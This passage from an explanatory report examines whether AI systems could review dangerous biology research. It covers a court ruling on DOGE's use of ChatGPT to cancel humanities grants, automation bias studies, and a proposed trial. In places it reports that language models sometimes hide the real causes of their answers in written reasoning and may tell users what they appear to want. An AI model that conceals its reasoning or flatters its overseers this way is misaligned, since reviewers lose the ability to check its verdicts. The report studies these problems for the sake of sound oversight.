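The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing and that its answers had only supplied context. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI could make the same excuse, but most accept their punishment. If other courts agree, an agency that adopted an AI reviewer's verdict on a biology grant could not escape a constitutional claim by blaming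 the software.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a page on one of the two lawsuits the court combined. It seems no higher court had decided the appeal by early December, so the ruling could still be overturned. For now, it is one trial judge's opinion, which other courts don't have to follow.

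A safety review would be harder to challenge on similar grounds. NEH grants pay for people to express their own ideas, and the judge found that officials had cancelled them because of those ideas. An agency that refuses to fund an experiment because the virus might escape is not objecting to anyone's opinion. Free speech would probably matter more if reviewers tried to keep finished results out of a journal.

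The problem of missing authority could carry over more easily. Officially, DOGE only gave advice, but McMahon found that in practice it made the decisions, and that an executive order could not give it powers Congress had not granted. The ITPRB is also officially an adviser, and a government policy, not a law, created it. If agencies automatically followed its recommendations, or an AI reviewer's, a rejected applicant might argue that the wrong party had decided. Congress could reduce that risk by passing the Risky Research Review Act, which would establish a review board by law.

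McMahon used two kinds of evidence to tell advice from a decision. McDonald could not explain why some grants survived while similar ones did not, and there was no sign that Fox had ever overruled ChatGPT. A university could check a committee that uses AI in the same way, by asking members to explain in their own words why two similar proposals got different results and by counting how often the committee rejects the AI reviewer's verdict. The explanations would probably be more informative than the count, because a committee that never disagreed with a very accurate system might still be doing its job.

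The case is weak evidence of how accurate a well-designed AI reviewer would be. Fox gave ChatGPT a short description, an undefined term and a question so broad that almost any museum could qualify. A biosafety reviewer would have the full proposal and the policy's definitions. The U.S. Government describes that policy as "a single, clear standard", but whoever wrote the AI reviewer's instructions would still have to define "substantial" risk or let the model use whatever meaning it had learned in training.

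In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer who studies how agencies use AI, concludes from the case that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can check the work. Although anyone can check whether a concert recording has much to do with DEI, an official who isn't a virologist can't check a forecast that a virus will become resistant to a vaccine.

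An official who can't check an AI reviewer's forecast couldn't check a virologist's either. Officials rely on experts because they can question them, get a second opinion and look at how earlier predictions turned out. They could do all three with an AI reviewer if somebody kept a record of its forecasts, though its answers would be less useful if they didn't reflect how it had reached its verdict.

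### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Committee minutes and an AI reviewer's written reasons can both leave out the real cause of a decision. Minutes contain only what members chose to say and somebody chose to write down. Official letters can be even less informative. In one version of its letter, the NEH told grant holders that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and that it was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

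People can also be honestly wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. A committee member could similarly favour a proposal because it came first on the agenda, but sincerely believe its design was the reason.

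Language models also don't always report what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written steps.

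An AI system's biosafety verdict would probably depend on both written reasoning and reasoning that it doesn't write out. The system might need many written steps to forecast how an altered virus would behave, and a reader could follow them. But a bias in favour of a famous university might affect the verdict without appearing in any of those steps. If a newer model could make the whole forecast without writing out its steps, its written reasons would be weaker evidence of how it reached the verdict.

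The order of the reply also matters, because a language model writes from beginning to end. Fox told ChatGPT to start with yes or no and then explain, so unless ChatGPT had reasoned before replying, the explanation came too late to affect the answer. An AI reviewer should at least set out its evidence before it gives a verdict. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. That is possible, but ChatGPT also answered no for some grants.

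A better way to find the cause is to change one thing and run the review again. The NEH records happen to include a similar comparison. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war. The reason it gave for the no was that the project "focuses on veterans", which was also true of the first. McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The two projects also differed in other ways, so a firmer test would resubmit the first description without the words "Chinese American".

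An investigator whose bird-vaccine project was refused could ask for the same kind of test. The operators might run the proposal again with the university's name changed or the fourth experiment removed. A committee can't do this properly because its members would remember the first version.

| | Committee minutes | An AI reviewer's written reasons | A full log of the AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
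| What is in it | A summary of the discussion and the vote | The model's explanation of its verdict | The model version, instructions, proposal and every output |
| Can outsiders read it? | Yes for biosafety committees, with some parts blacked out | Only if the operator releases them | Only if the operator releases it |
| Can anyone repeat the review? | No | Not from the reasons alone | Yes, for as long as the model is available |
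| Does it show the real cause? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not by itself, but people can use it to test possible causes |

A log is useful only if officials share it. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them showed that anyone had used AI. After the judge ordered it to look further, it produced about 3,700 more, which showed how Fox had used ChatGPT. The grant holders had to sue to get these documents. A biologist with one refused proposal might not be able to afford to sue, so a university or agency would need to give applicants the log routinely, with any hazardous details removed.

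### Appeals

An appeal to the same AI reviewer would probably produce the same answer, so it should go to people, or at least to a different system. This matters more because US courts may offer little help. The law is unsettled, but two Supreme Court emergency orders from 2025 suggest that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which, as McMahon notes, has no general power to order an agency to reverse its decision.

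Appeals also correct only false alarms, in which a reviewer blocks a safe project. An investigator who loses a grant this way has good reason to appeal. When a reviewer misses a dangerous project, the investigator has no reason to complain, and the laboratory's neighbours don't know about the mistake.

The imaginary reviewer that was right 95 per cent of the time caught 95 proposals of concern, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 495 harmless ones. If half of the wrongly flagged investigators appealed and won, about 250 false alarms would disappear, but all 5 misses would remain. Some of the 95 investigators whose projects were correctly flagged would appeal too, and a few might win.

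Over time the operators would hear about hundreds of unfair refusals and hardly any wrong approvals, so they would face steady pressure to make the system more lenient. A committee would face the same pressure. Random audits of approved proposals would partly offset it, as would a way for laboratory staff and neighbours to request a second look, though neighbours could do so only if they knew about the project.

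### Publishing the criteria

Applicants need to know a standard to challenge it, but publishing it also shows dishonest applicants how to get round it. NIH has recently screened grants against a standard it has not published. According to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*, the agency told staff to scan grants with a "text analysis tool" for terms that may conflict with the administration's priorities. When the tool flags a project, staff must examine it by hand, and NIH issues no new money until they have dealt with the problem. The health department's spokesman said the tool upheld scientific rigour, but did not answer questions about who developed it, which terms it flags or whether it uses AI.

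In 2026, an NIH programme director told Government Executive for *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* that the agency's own staff had not received the list of terms either. The director and some colleagues had compiled their own list from terms that had caused trouble before. If the tool flagged the phrase "diverse perspectives", staff could write a justification for it, or the scientist could change it to "various perspectives". The director did not know who made the final decision on a flagged word, and NIH's spokesperson did not answer that question. NIH said it relied on long-standing review processes and based its funding decisions on several factors, including scientific merit.

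This account comes mostly from one unnamed employee, and some of the changes NIH wants go beyond wording. The guidance that NOTUS obtained suggests that a project framed around "health equity" might instead study how to reduce a particular health disparity. But replacing "diverse" with "various" does not change the research. Staff never saw the list, but they learned a little more about what was on it from each flagged grant and worked out how to get past the tool. Secrecy made the review slower and harder to dispute, and it did not prevent evasion.

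How much a published criterion helps a dishonest applicant depends on what it measures. Learner drivers who know their test will include parking practise it and get better at it. If they also knew the exact route, they could memorise it and still be poor drivers. An AI reviewer's operators could safely publish a rule that an altered virus must be unable to reproduce, because applicants would most easily satisfy it by using a safer virus. If the operators published a list of phrases that raised a proposal's risk score, applicants would most easily respond by deleting the phrases without changing the research.

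The operators could therefore publish the definitions, the thresholds and some worked examples. They could keep the test cases private, along with detailed descriptions of hazards, which might help someone cause harm. An independent auditor could check that the private material matched the public rules. Neither this arrangement nor full secrecy would stop an applicant from describing a safer virus and then using a different one.

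Publishing the standard would also make penalties fairer, because investigators could read it before making an attestation that, if false, could bar them from federal funding.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if nobody chose an AI reviewer's limit on risk, its operators could find it by submitting copies of the bird-vaccine proposal that differed only in the estimated chance of making the virus resistant, say 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent. If the system passed the first two and flagged the others, its limit for that kind of harm would be between 2 and 5 per cent. People could then argue about whether that limit was right.

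In the humanities case, Congress had already set the standard. The law that created NEH directs it to support work that reflects the country's diverse heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. McMahon found nothing to show that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the law, and an eight-word question to ChatGPT replaced Congress's standard. Whoever writes an AI reviewer's instructions can unintentionally change a standard in the same way unless someone compares the instructions with the law or policy they are supposed to apply.

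Scientists know the most about what could go wrong, so they are the obvious candidates to set the limit in biology. But the 18 experts who assessed the iGEM projects disagreed widely, and many scientists depend on grants for the kind of research they would be judging. Their expertise also doesn't determine how much risk farmers should have to accept.

Elected officials have a better claim to choose on the public's behalf, and voters can remove them. However, politicians often avoid hard choices by writing vague rules, which leave the decision to whoever applies them. They can also change the standard after each election, so a laboratory might start a five-year project under one limit and finish it under another. Such changes can be sudden, as when tuberculosis researchers' NIH awards stopped in 2025.

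Public consultation would involve the people who bear the risk. In 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant-DNA research, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents to study the question. The panel spent months hearing from scientists on both sides and recommended in early 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. This suggests that non-specialists can deal sensibly with a technical dispute if they have enough time. A government couldn't practically hold such an inquiry for every proposal, but it could hold one on the general limit. The panel would need people from more than one city, since misuse of a published method could hurt people anywhere.

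A conservative numerical limit, like those used in nuclear regulation, would be the easiest standard for software to apply. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. If that existing risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the limit for reactor accidents is about 5 in 10 million a year.

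Suppose a government applied the same limit to the risk that biology research poses to all 340 million people in the United States. The limit would allow an average of 170 deaths a year (340 million × 5 in 10 million). If the main fear was an epidemic that would kill a million Americans, all the country's projects together could have no more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of causing one each year. If 100 projects shared that risk equally, each could have a yearly chance of about 1 in 600,000.

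Nobody can estimate the danger of a biology experiment that precisely. Engineers can work out much of a reactor's risk from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no similar record of how often people misuse published research. If one reviewer put a project's risk at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, and the limit fell between the two, they would argue about the estimate instead of about how much risk is acceptable. A rule that even the most pessimistic reasonable estimate must be below the limit would settle that dispute, but it might prohibit almost everything. A numerical limit would probably work better for laboratory accidents, where inspectors can count leaks and infections, than for misuse.

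### Whether people can delegate value judgements

Hosseini and colleagues hold that people should not outsource the value judgements in research oversight. The best reply is that people already delegate such judgements to committees. The neighbours of the bird-vaccine laboratory did not choose the members of the university's review entity, and most could not name one, yet those members decide how much risk the neighbours bear. The neighbours' protection comes from being able to find out what the committee decided, object to it and press for different rules or members. A public body could offer the same protection if an AI system made the decisions.

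If elected officials set a limit on risk after consulting the public, and an AI system applied it in a way that people could inspect and appeal against, people would still be making the value judgement. Speed cameras work similarly. When a town sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, its councillors weigh children's lives against drivers' time, and the camera only applies the limit they chose. Drivers can contest their fines, and voters can replace the councillors.

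Unlike a speed camera, which only has to measure speed, a biosafety reviewer has to decide what counts as a "significant" consequence for society. No instructions will cover every case. When they don't, an AI system has to rely on what it learned in training, as ChatGPT did with DEI, and nobody has chosen that standard or agreed to answer for it. The operators could tell the system to pass such cases to people, but it would not always recognise those cases.

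The reply therefore works best for routine proposals that the rule-makers foresaw, and is weakest for new kinds of experiment. The committee would also be improvising on those, but a journalist or a member of Congress can ask its members why they thought the risk was worth taking, and the university can replace them if they have no good answer. If an AI system had made the decision, those questions would have to go to the official who chose to rely on it. That official would need to understand the case well enough to defend the decision, which McDonald could not do for the grants that DOGE cancelled in his name.

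## Ways to divide the work between AI systems and committees, and how to test them

An official can defend a decision that relied on AI only if somebody had a real chance to catch the AI's mistakes. That chance depends on how a university or agency divides the work between the AI and the committee. The same AI system and committee could miss about a third of dangerous proposals under one arrangement and hardly any under another.

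### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Checks that the file is complete and finds similar past cases | Read and decide everything |
| Screening | Reads everything and flags some proposals | Read and decide only the flagged proposals |
| Separate judgements | Judges every proposal | Judge every proposal without seeing the AI's verdict; a flag from either side counts |
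| Audit | Reads proposals that investigators have declared harmless | Examine the ones it flags |
| AI decisions | Approves or refuses every proposal | Hear appeals |

Clerical help is the least controversial role for AI. The Innovation and Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommends AI for administrative work such as pre-screening applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. Clerical work also suits the models' tendencies. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) found that AI feedback on engineering proposals was mostly valid but leaned towards checking compliance. Using AI to find past cases is a little riskier, because a committee that sees an old approval first may repeat an old mistake.

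Some research funders already use AI to screen for quality. In September 2026 a British research network called CRANE used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity call before anyone had read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). Academics protested, and ten days later the network had agreed to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). If a safety screener wrongly cleared a dangerous project, no such protest would follow.

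Other funders are more careful. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, in which an algorithm suggests proposals to remove and a human overseer checks its suggestions. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a funder that rejects a proposal without full review only if the AI and two human reviewers all think it weak. This funder requires agreement for early rejection, the step it most fears getting wrong. In biosafety that step is approval, so the equivalent rule would clear a proposal only if the AI and the committee both thought it safe.

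### How the errors combine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI system and the committee each miss 20 per cent of dangerous proposals, and that their errors are independent. Under screening, the AI flags 80 per cent of the dangerous proposals and the committee recognises 80 per cent of those, so together they catch 64 per cent and miss 36 per cent. If either can flag a proposal, only the dangerous proposals that both miss get through, which is 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2).

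Screening raises fewer false alarms than the either-can-flag rule. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless proposals, screening stops 0.25 per cent of them, while the either-can-flag rule flags about 10 per cent.

| | Dangerous proposals missed, independent errors | Dangerous proposals missed, identical errors | Harmless proposals flagged or refused, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
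| Committee decides, with clerical help | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| People see only what the AI flags | 36% | 20% | 0.25% |
| Either can flag | 4% | 20% | 9.75% |
| AI decides, and half of those it refuses appeal to the committee | 28% | 20% | 2.6% |

Appeals let some dangerous projects through because the committee makes mistakes too. If every refused applicant appealed, the committee would approve a fifth of the dangerous projects that the AI had refused. In total, 36 per cent of dangerous projects would then get through, the same as under screening.

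The errors of real pairs of reviewers are probably partly correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the either-can-flag rule would miss 12 per cent and screening would miss 28 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for an AI system and a biosafety committee. The correlation may be high when both depend on what the applicant chose to write, and lower when a committee member has visited the laboratory.

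The review process also needs a way to resolve flags. If a third reviewer with the same error rates settled every disagreement, misses would rise from 4 to about 10 per cent, but false alarms would fall from nearly 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. If only the AI flagged the bird-vaccine proposal, the committee could first ask the investigator about the fourth experiment. The committee should not be able to dismiss the flag just by repeating its original view, because that would give it a veto over the AI and return the miss rate to 20 per cent.

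### Auditing proposals that investigators declared harmless

In the earlier example, investigators declared 10,000 proposals harmless and were wrong about 100 of them. If the national review body (ITPRB) audited a random quarter of the proposals, the most the 2026 policy allows, it would see about 25 of those 100. Auditors who missed a fifth of these would recognise 20.

With the same error rates as before, an AI system would flag 575 of the 10,000 proposals, including 80 of the dangerous ones, and the auditors would recognise 64 of those 80. They could then read another 1,925 proposals, chosen at random from the ones the AI had passed, and would expect to recognise about three more dangerous ones. They would find about 67 dangerous proposals instead of 20 for the same amount of reading.

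The random part of the audit finds few dangerous proposals, but it is worth keeping because it shows what the AI misses. If auditors read only flagged proposals, they could not tell a system with a large blind spot from one without.

The U.S. Government policy allows the ITPRB to "randomly review and audit" attestations. That permission might not cover proposals that an AI system picked out. Funding agencies already have to check attestations, so they could run the AI system and leave the random audit to the ITPRB.

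Using AI for audits requires less proof of accuracy than the other uses of AI judgement, because a poor system would waste the auditors' time but would not remove an existing check. The main danger is that investigators, universities or agencies would become less careful, expecting the AI to catch their mistakes.

### Why a human signature may add little

The either-can-flag rule works only if the committee makes its own judgement. If the AI misses 20 per cent of dangerous proposals, and members see its verdict first and adopt it nine times out of ten, the committee will catch very few of the proposals the AI missed. Together they would miss 18.4 per cent, so almost all of the rule's benefit would be lost even though a committee still signed off.

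This could happen even to diligent members. In the audit example, only about one in 470 of the proposals that the AI passed was dangerous. A member who carefully rechecked 100 of them a year would come across a dangerous one about every five years, and would eventually come to see checking as a waste of time.

Experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent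 of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared both kinds of advice with no advice. Correct advice helped a lot, but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were on their own.

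Experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones when a supposed AI system miscategorised mammograms, in a study by Dratsch and colleagues summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Very experienced radiologists were correct 46 per cent of the time in these cases, compared with 20 per cent for inexperienced readers. When the system gave the right category, the very experienced radiologists were correct 82 per cent of the time. The study gave ten correct suggestions first to build trust, then wrong ones on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, so these figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

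Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many demonstrations of automation bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker bias or none. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors with the chatbot weren't copying its assessments.

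However, those doctors could examine the patient, while a committee member checking a forecast about an altered virus may have only the proposal and the AI's argument to examine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, so biosafety committees could be more vulnerable than doctors.

### Whether people with AI advice beat either alone

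The largest summary of the evidence, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone.

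An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, shows when this happens. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than the better partner alone when the human was stronger, and 0.54 worse when the AI was stronger. People who were better than the AI seem to have known when to ignore it, while those who were worse often overruled it when it was right.

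This supports the case for AI decisions if AI systems are better judges than committees. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and few of the experiments resembled a committee looking for a rare danger. The either-can-flag rule also avoids part of the problem. In many of these experiments, a person received the AI's advice and then gave the final answer, so the person could overrule a good AI answer. Under the either-can-flag rule, a weak committee can add flags, some of them false, but it cannot cancel a correct flag from the AI.

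Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In biosafety review, the AI might search the literature on a virus while a committee member inspects the lab's ventilation. The comparison was exploratory, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

### Recording the human judgement first

Committee members could limit automation bias by writing down their verdicts before they see the AI's. The best test of this order comes from medicine and had mixed results.

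In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Doctors averaged 75 per cent with ordinary resources, 82 per cent when they answered first and then revised, and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, although the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

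Recording the human view first therefore did not make the final answers more accurate. With an AI that strong, deferring to it may have been a good strategy. The case for the rule in biosafety is instead that it preserves two chances to notice a danger and lets a university see how often committee members change their minds and whether they were right to. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their view first improved their score on the diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and lowered it in 8 per cent.

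The committee's opinion can also influence the AI's. When doctors pasted their answers in with the case, the AI's own list contained all three of their diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen their answers, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. A university should therefore run the AI on the proposal alone and seal the result.

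Other precautions might help:

- **Make disagreement easy.** In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. A committee that demands a two-page memo from anyone who disagrees with the AI will probably get few memos.
- **Plant test proposals.** Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to keep screeners alert. A university could put an invented dangerous proposal into the pile now and then, which would give members something to find and show whether they were still looking.
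- **Treat explanations with caution.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A committee could ask the AI for the strongest evidence against its own verdict.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a similar design from social science in which researchers must approve choices about an AI-run analysis before they can see its results. The study did not measure how carefully they made those choices, so it illustrates the design without testing it.

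### Cost and delay

Little evidence exists on what biosafety review costs. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2023 accreditation report in which the annual budgets of institutional review boards (IRBs) ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million. They say similar figures for biosafety committees are not readily available, although anecdotes suggest the committees need comparable investment.

Delay is easier to see in ordinary grant review. Thorne and colleagues report that the number of competitive applications in the United Kingdom has nearly doubled since 2017, and that decisions on major schemes now often take more than 18 months. The clearest measured time saving comes from having applicants review each other's proposals, which needs no AI and shortened the process by about three months, according to the UK government. This would be a poor way to review dangerous research, since applicants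 might be lenient with each other, but it shows how much time can be spent finding reviewers and waiting for them.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much time AI saves in biosafety review. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 medical trial in which doctors with access to a language model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that could be due to chance. Faster reading might not help a biosafety committee much. If the committee meets once a month, reading the bird-vaccine proposal in one hour instead of two will not make the meeting happen sooner. A completeness check before the meeting could save more time, because a missing form discovered at the meeting can delay the applicant by a month.

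The arrangements that save the most work also tend to miss the most. If 100 of 10,000 proposals were dangerous, people would read only 575 proposals under screening, but 36 dangerous ones would get through. Under the either-can-flag rule, only four would get through, but people would read all 10,000 and handle about 965 false alarms, compared with 495 for a committee alone. If every false alarm went to the ITPRB, about 470 more harmless projects could each wait up to 90 days, or longer, so universities would need a quick way to settle the easy ones.

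Recording human verdicts first takes little extra time by comparison. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took about a minute longer per case when they answered before the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A decisive trial

A trial could show which arrangement works best without letting the AI make real decisions. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, plans to start exploring AI-assisted assessment of ordinary grants with a retrospective trial. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project that is testing four roles for AI on past applications, including triage and third reviewer. The researchers plan to measure consistency, turnaround time and workload. A biosafety trial would be harder because it would also need to measure how often each arrangement misses a dangerous proposal.

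The trial needs about 200 dangerous proposals to have a good chance of distinguishing a reviewer that misses 10 per cent of them from one that misses 20 per cent. If one real proposal in 100 is dangerous, the organisers would have to collect 20,000 to find that many, so they would have to construct most of the dangerous ones.

Thorne and colleagues took six real proposals and made 42 kinds of damaging change, such as an unrealistic timetable, then checked whether AI reviewers noticed. The systems readily found proposals that didn't fit the funding call but mostly missed unclear writing. A biosafety trial could work in the same way, taking a past proposal such as the bird-vaccine project and writing two versions, one with a safe strain in the fourth experiment and one with a strain that raises concern. It should also include harmless proposals that sound alarming, or a reviewer could score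 well by reacting to frightening words. The organisers would have to keep all the test proposals secure.

A trial could have 20 committees from different kinds of university each judge 60 of 400 proposals, so that three committees read each one. All the committees would get the same description of the laboratory. Members would record their own verdicts and confidence before discussing a proposal. If five members of each committee spent two hours on each proposal, the trial would take 12,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1.2 million, which is within the range of annual budgets for a single IRB.

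Several models from different companies would judge all 400, without filters that block biology questions. One model playing several roles would not be enough. Thorne and colleagues found that a "council" of five characters, including a cost analyst and a sceptic, did no better than a single review. Asking one model to review the proposal section by section worked better.

**Repetition and rewording.** Each model would judge every proposal several times, in several wordings, some with the university's name changed. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized models on 2,267 British grant applications, with up to ten differently worded requests for each application. It averaged the scores because single scores were unreliable. The biosafety trial should report how much the judgments vary as well as their average,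 since an applicant may get only one review.

Every model in that study also gave more generous scores than the human reviewers did, and over a narrower range. The organisers would therefore need to set each model's threshold on a separate batch of proposals before the trial.

A reference panel of perhaps 25 specialists, none from the participating committees, would decide which proposals were really of concern. They would vote privately, question the people who wrote the proposals, read the best arguments on each side without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them, and then vote again. If the panel stayed almost evenly split on a proposal, it would count as contested, and no judgment of it would be marked wrong.

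The panel should cast its first vote before seeing the committees' verdicts. In Thelwall and colleagues' data, members of funding panels agreed with each other more than the initial reviewers did (an average correlation of 0.38, against 0.24). But the panel members had all read the initial reviewers' scores and comments, which may explain some of the agreement. The best model's correlation with individual initial reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between those reviewers. These correlations don't show whose judgments were right, so the biosafety trial needs planted dangers as well as a panel.

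**The effect of advice.** In a second round, with new constructed proposals, the organisers would randomly decide whether a committee saw the AI's verdict before reaching its own, afterwards or not at all. Some of the AI's verdicts would be deliberately wrong. In a similar experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified an aircraft, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The organisers could count how often advice moved a committee from a right verdict to a wrong one, or the reverse.

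Randomising at this scale is practical. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers at a machine-learning conference to a strict or a permissive rule on using AI, and could compare reviews from both groups for 940 papers. Some biosafety committees should get other help instead of AI, such as worked examples and a full-time staff member, so that the trial also tests the remedy reformers propose.

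Reviewers will be more alert than usual in a test where every second proposal contains a danger. The AI systems would therefore also go through a year-long silent period, judging real proposals as they arrived while the committees decided as usual without seeing the AI verdicts. Afterwards, the reference panel would examine every disagreement, as well as a random sample of the proposals that both sides had passed, to look for dangers that both had missed.

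Sealing the verdicts raises an ethical problem, because if an AI system correctly warned that a project could start an epidemic, it would be wrong to keep that warning sealed for a year. A small independent group could open the most serious warnings at once and pass on any that it found convincing. This would interfere slightly with the experiment, but the organisers could count those cases separately.

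### Which results would favour each view

| Measure | Favours AI decisions | Favours AI as an assistant | Favours repairing the institutions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms | The AI does better on both than nearly all committees, even on new kinds of experiment | The AI and the committees do about equally well but miss different proposals | Committees with good staff and training match the AI |
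| Disagreements | The AI is nearly always right | Each side is right often enough to be worth hearing | Committees are right mainly when someone has visited the laboratory |
| Rewording | The AI's verdicts hardly change | Some verdicts change, and people notice the problem | Everyone fails when the proposal leaves out the danger |
| Effect of AI advice | Committees make the AI's verdicts worse | Committees improve once they have recorded their own view | Worked examples and staff help as much as AI |

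The results would have to be strong to justify letting the AI approve projects by itself. Suppose approving a dangerous project is 20 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If a committee wants to stop a project the AI has cleared, overruling the AI does more good than harm as long as the committee is right more than one time in 21. If it wants to clear a project the AI has stopped, it needs to be right more than 20 times in 21. So even a committee much worse than the AI at judging proposals might deserve the power to stop projects the AI has cleared, but not to clear projects the AI has stopped.

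The trial could also have each model flag unfamiliar proposals. A model that did this reliably might clear familiar experiments and leave the rest to committees.

Hosseini and colleagues object that people should make the value judgements, and no score in the trial would resolve that objection. But if committee members and the reference panel separately recorded how likely they thought harm was and how much risk they would accept, the trial could show how many of their disagreements were about values.

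The organisers should publish the pass marks before they see any results, including how many misses would rule out each arrangement. Otherwise a supplier could cite the average score, a committee could cite the one danger that only its members noticed, and both could claim the trial proved them right.
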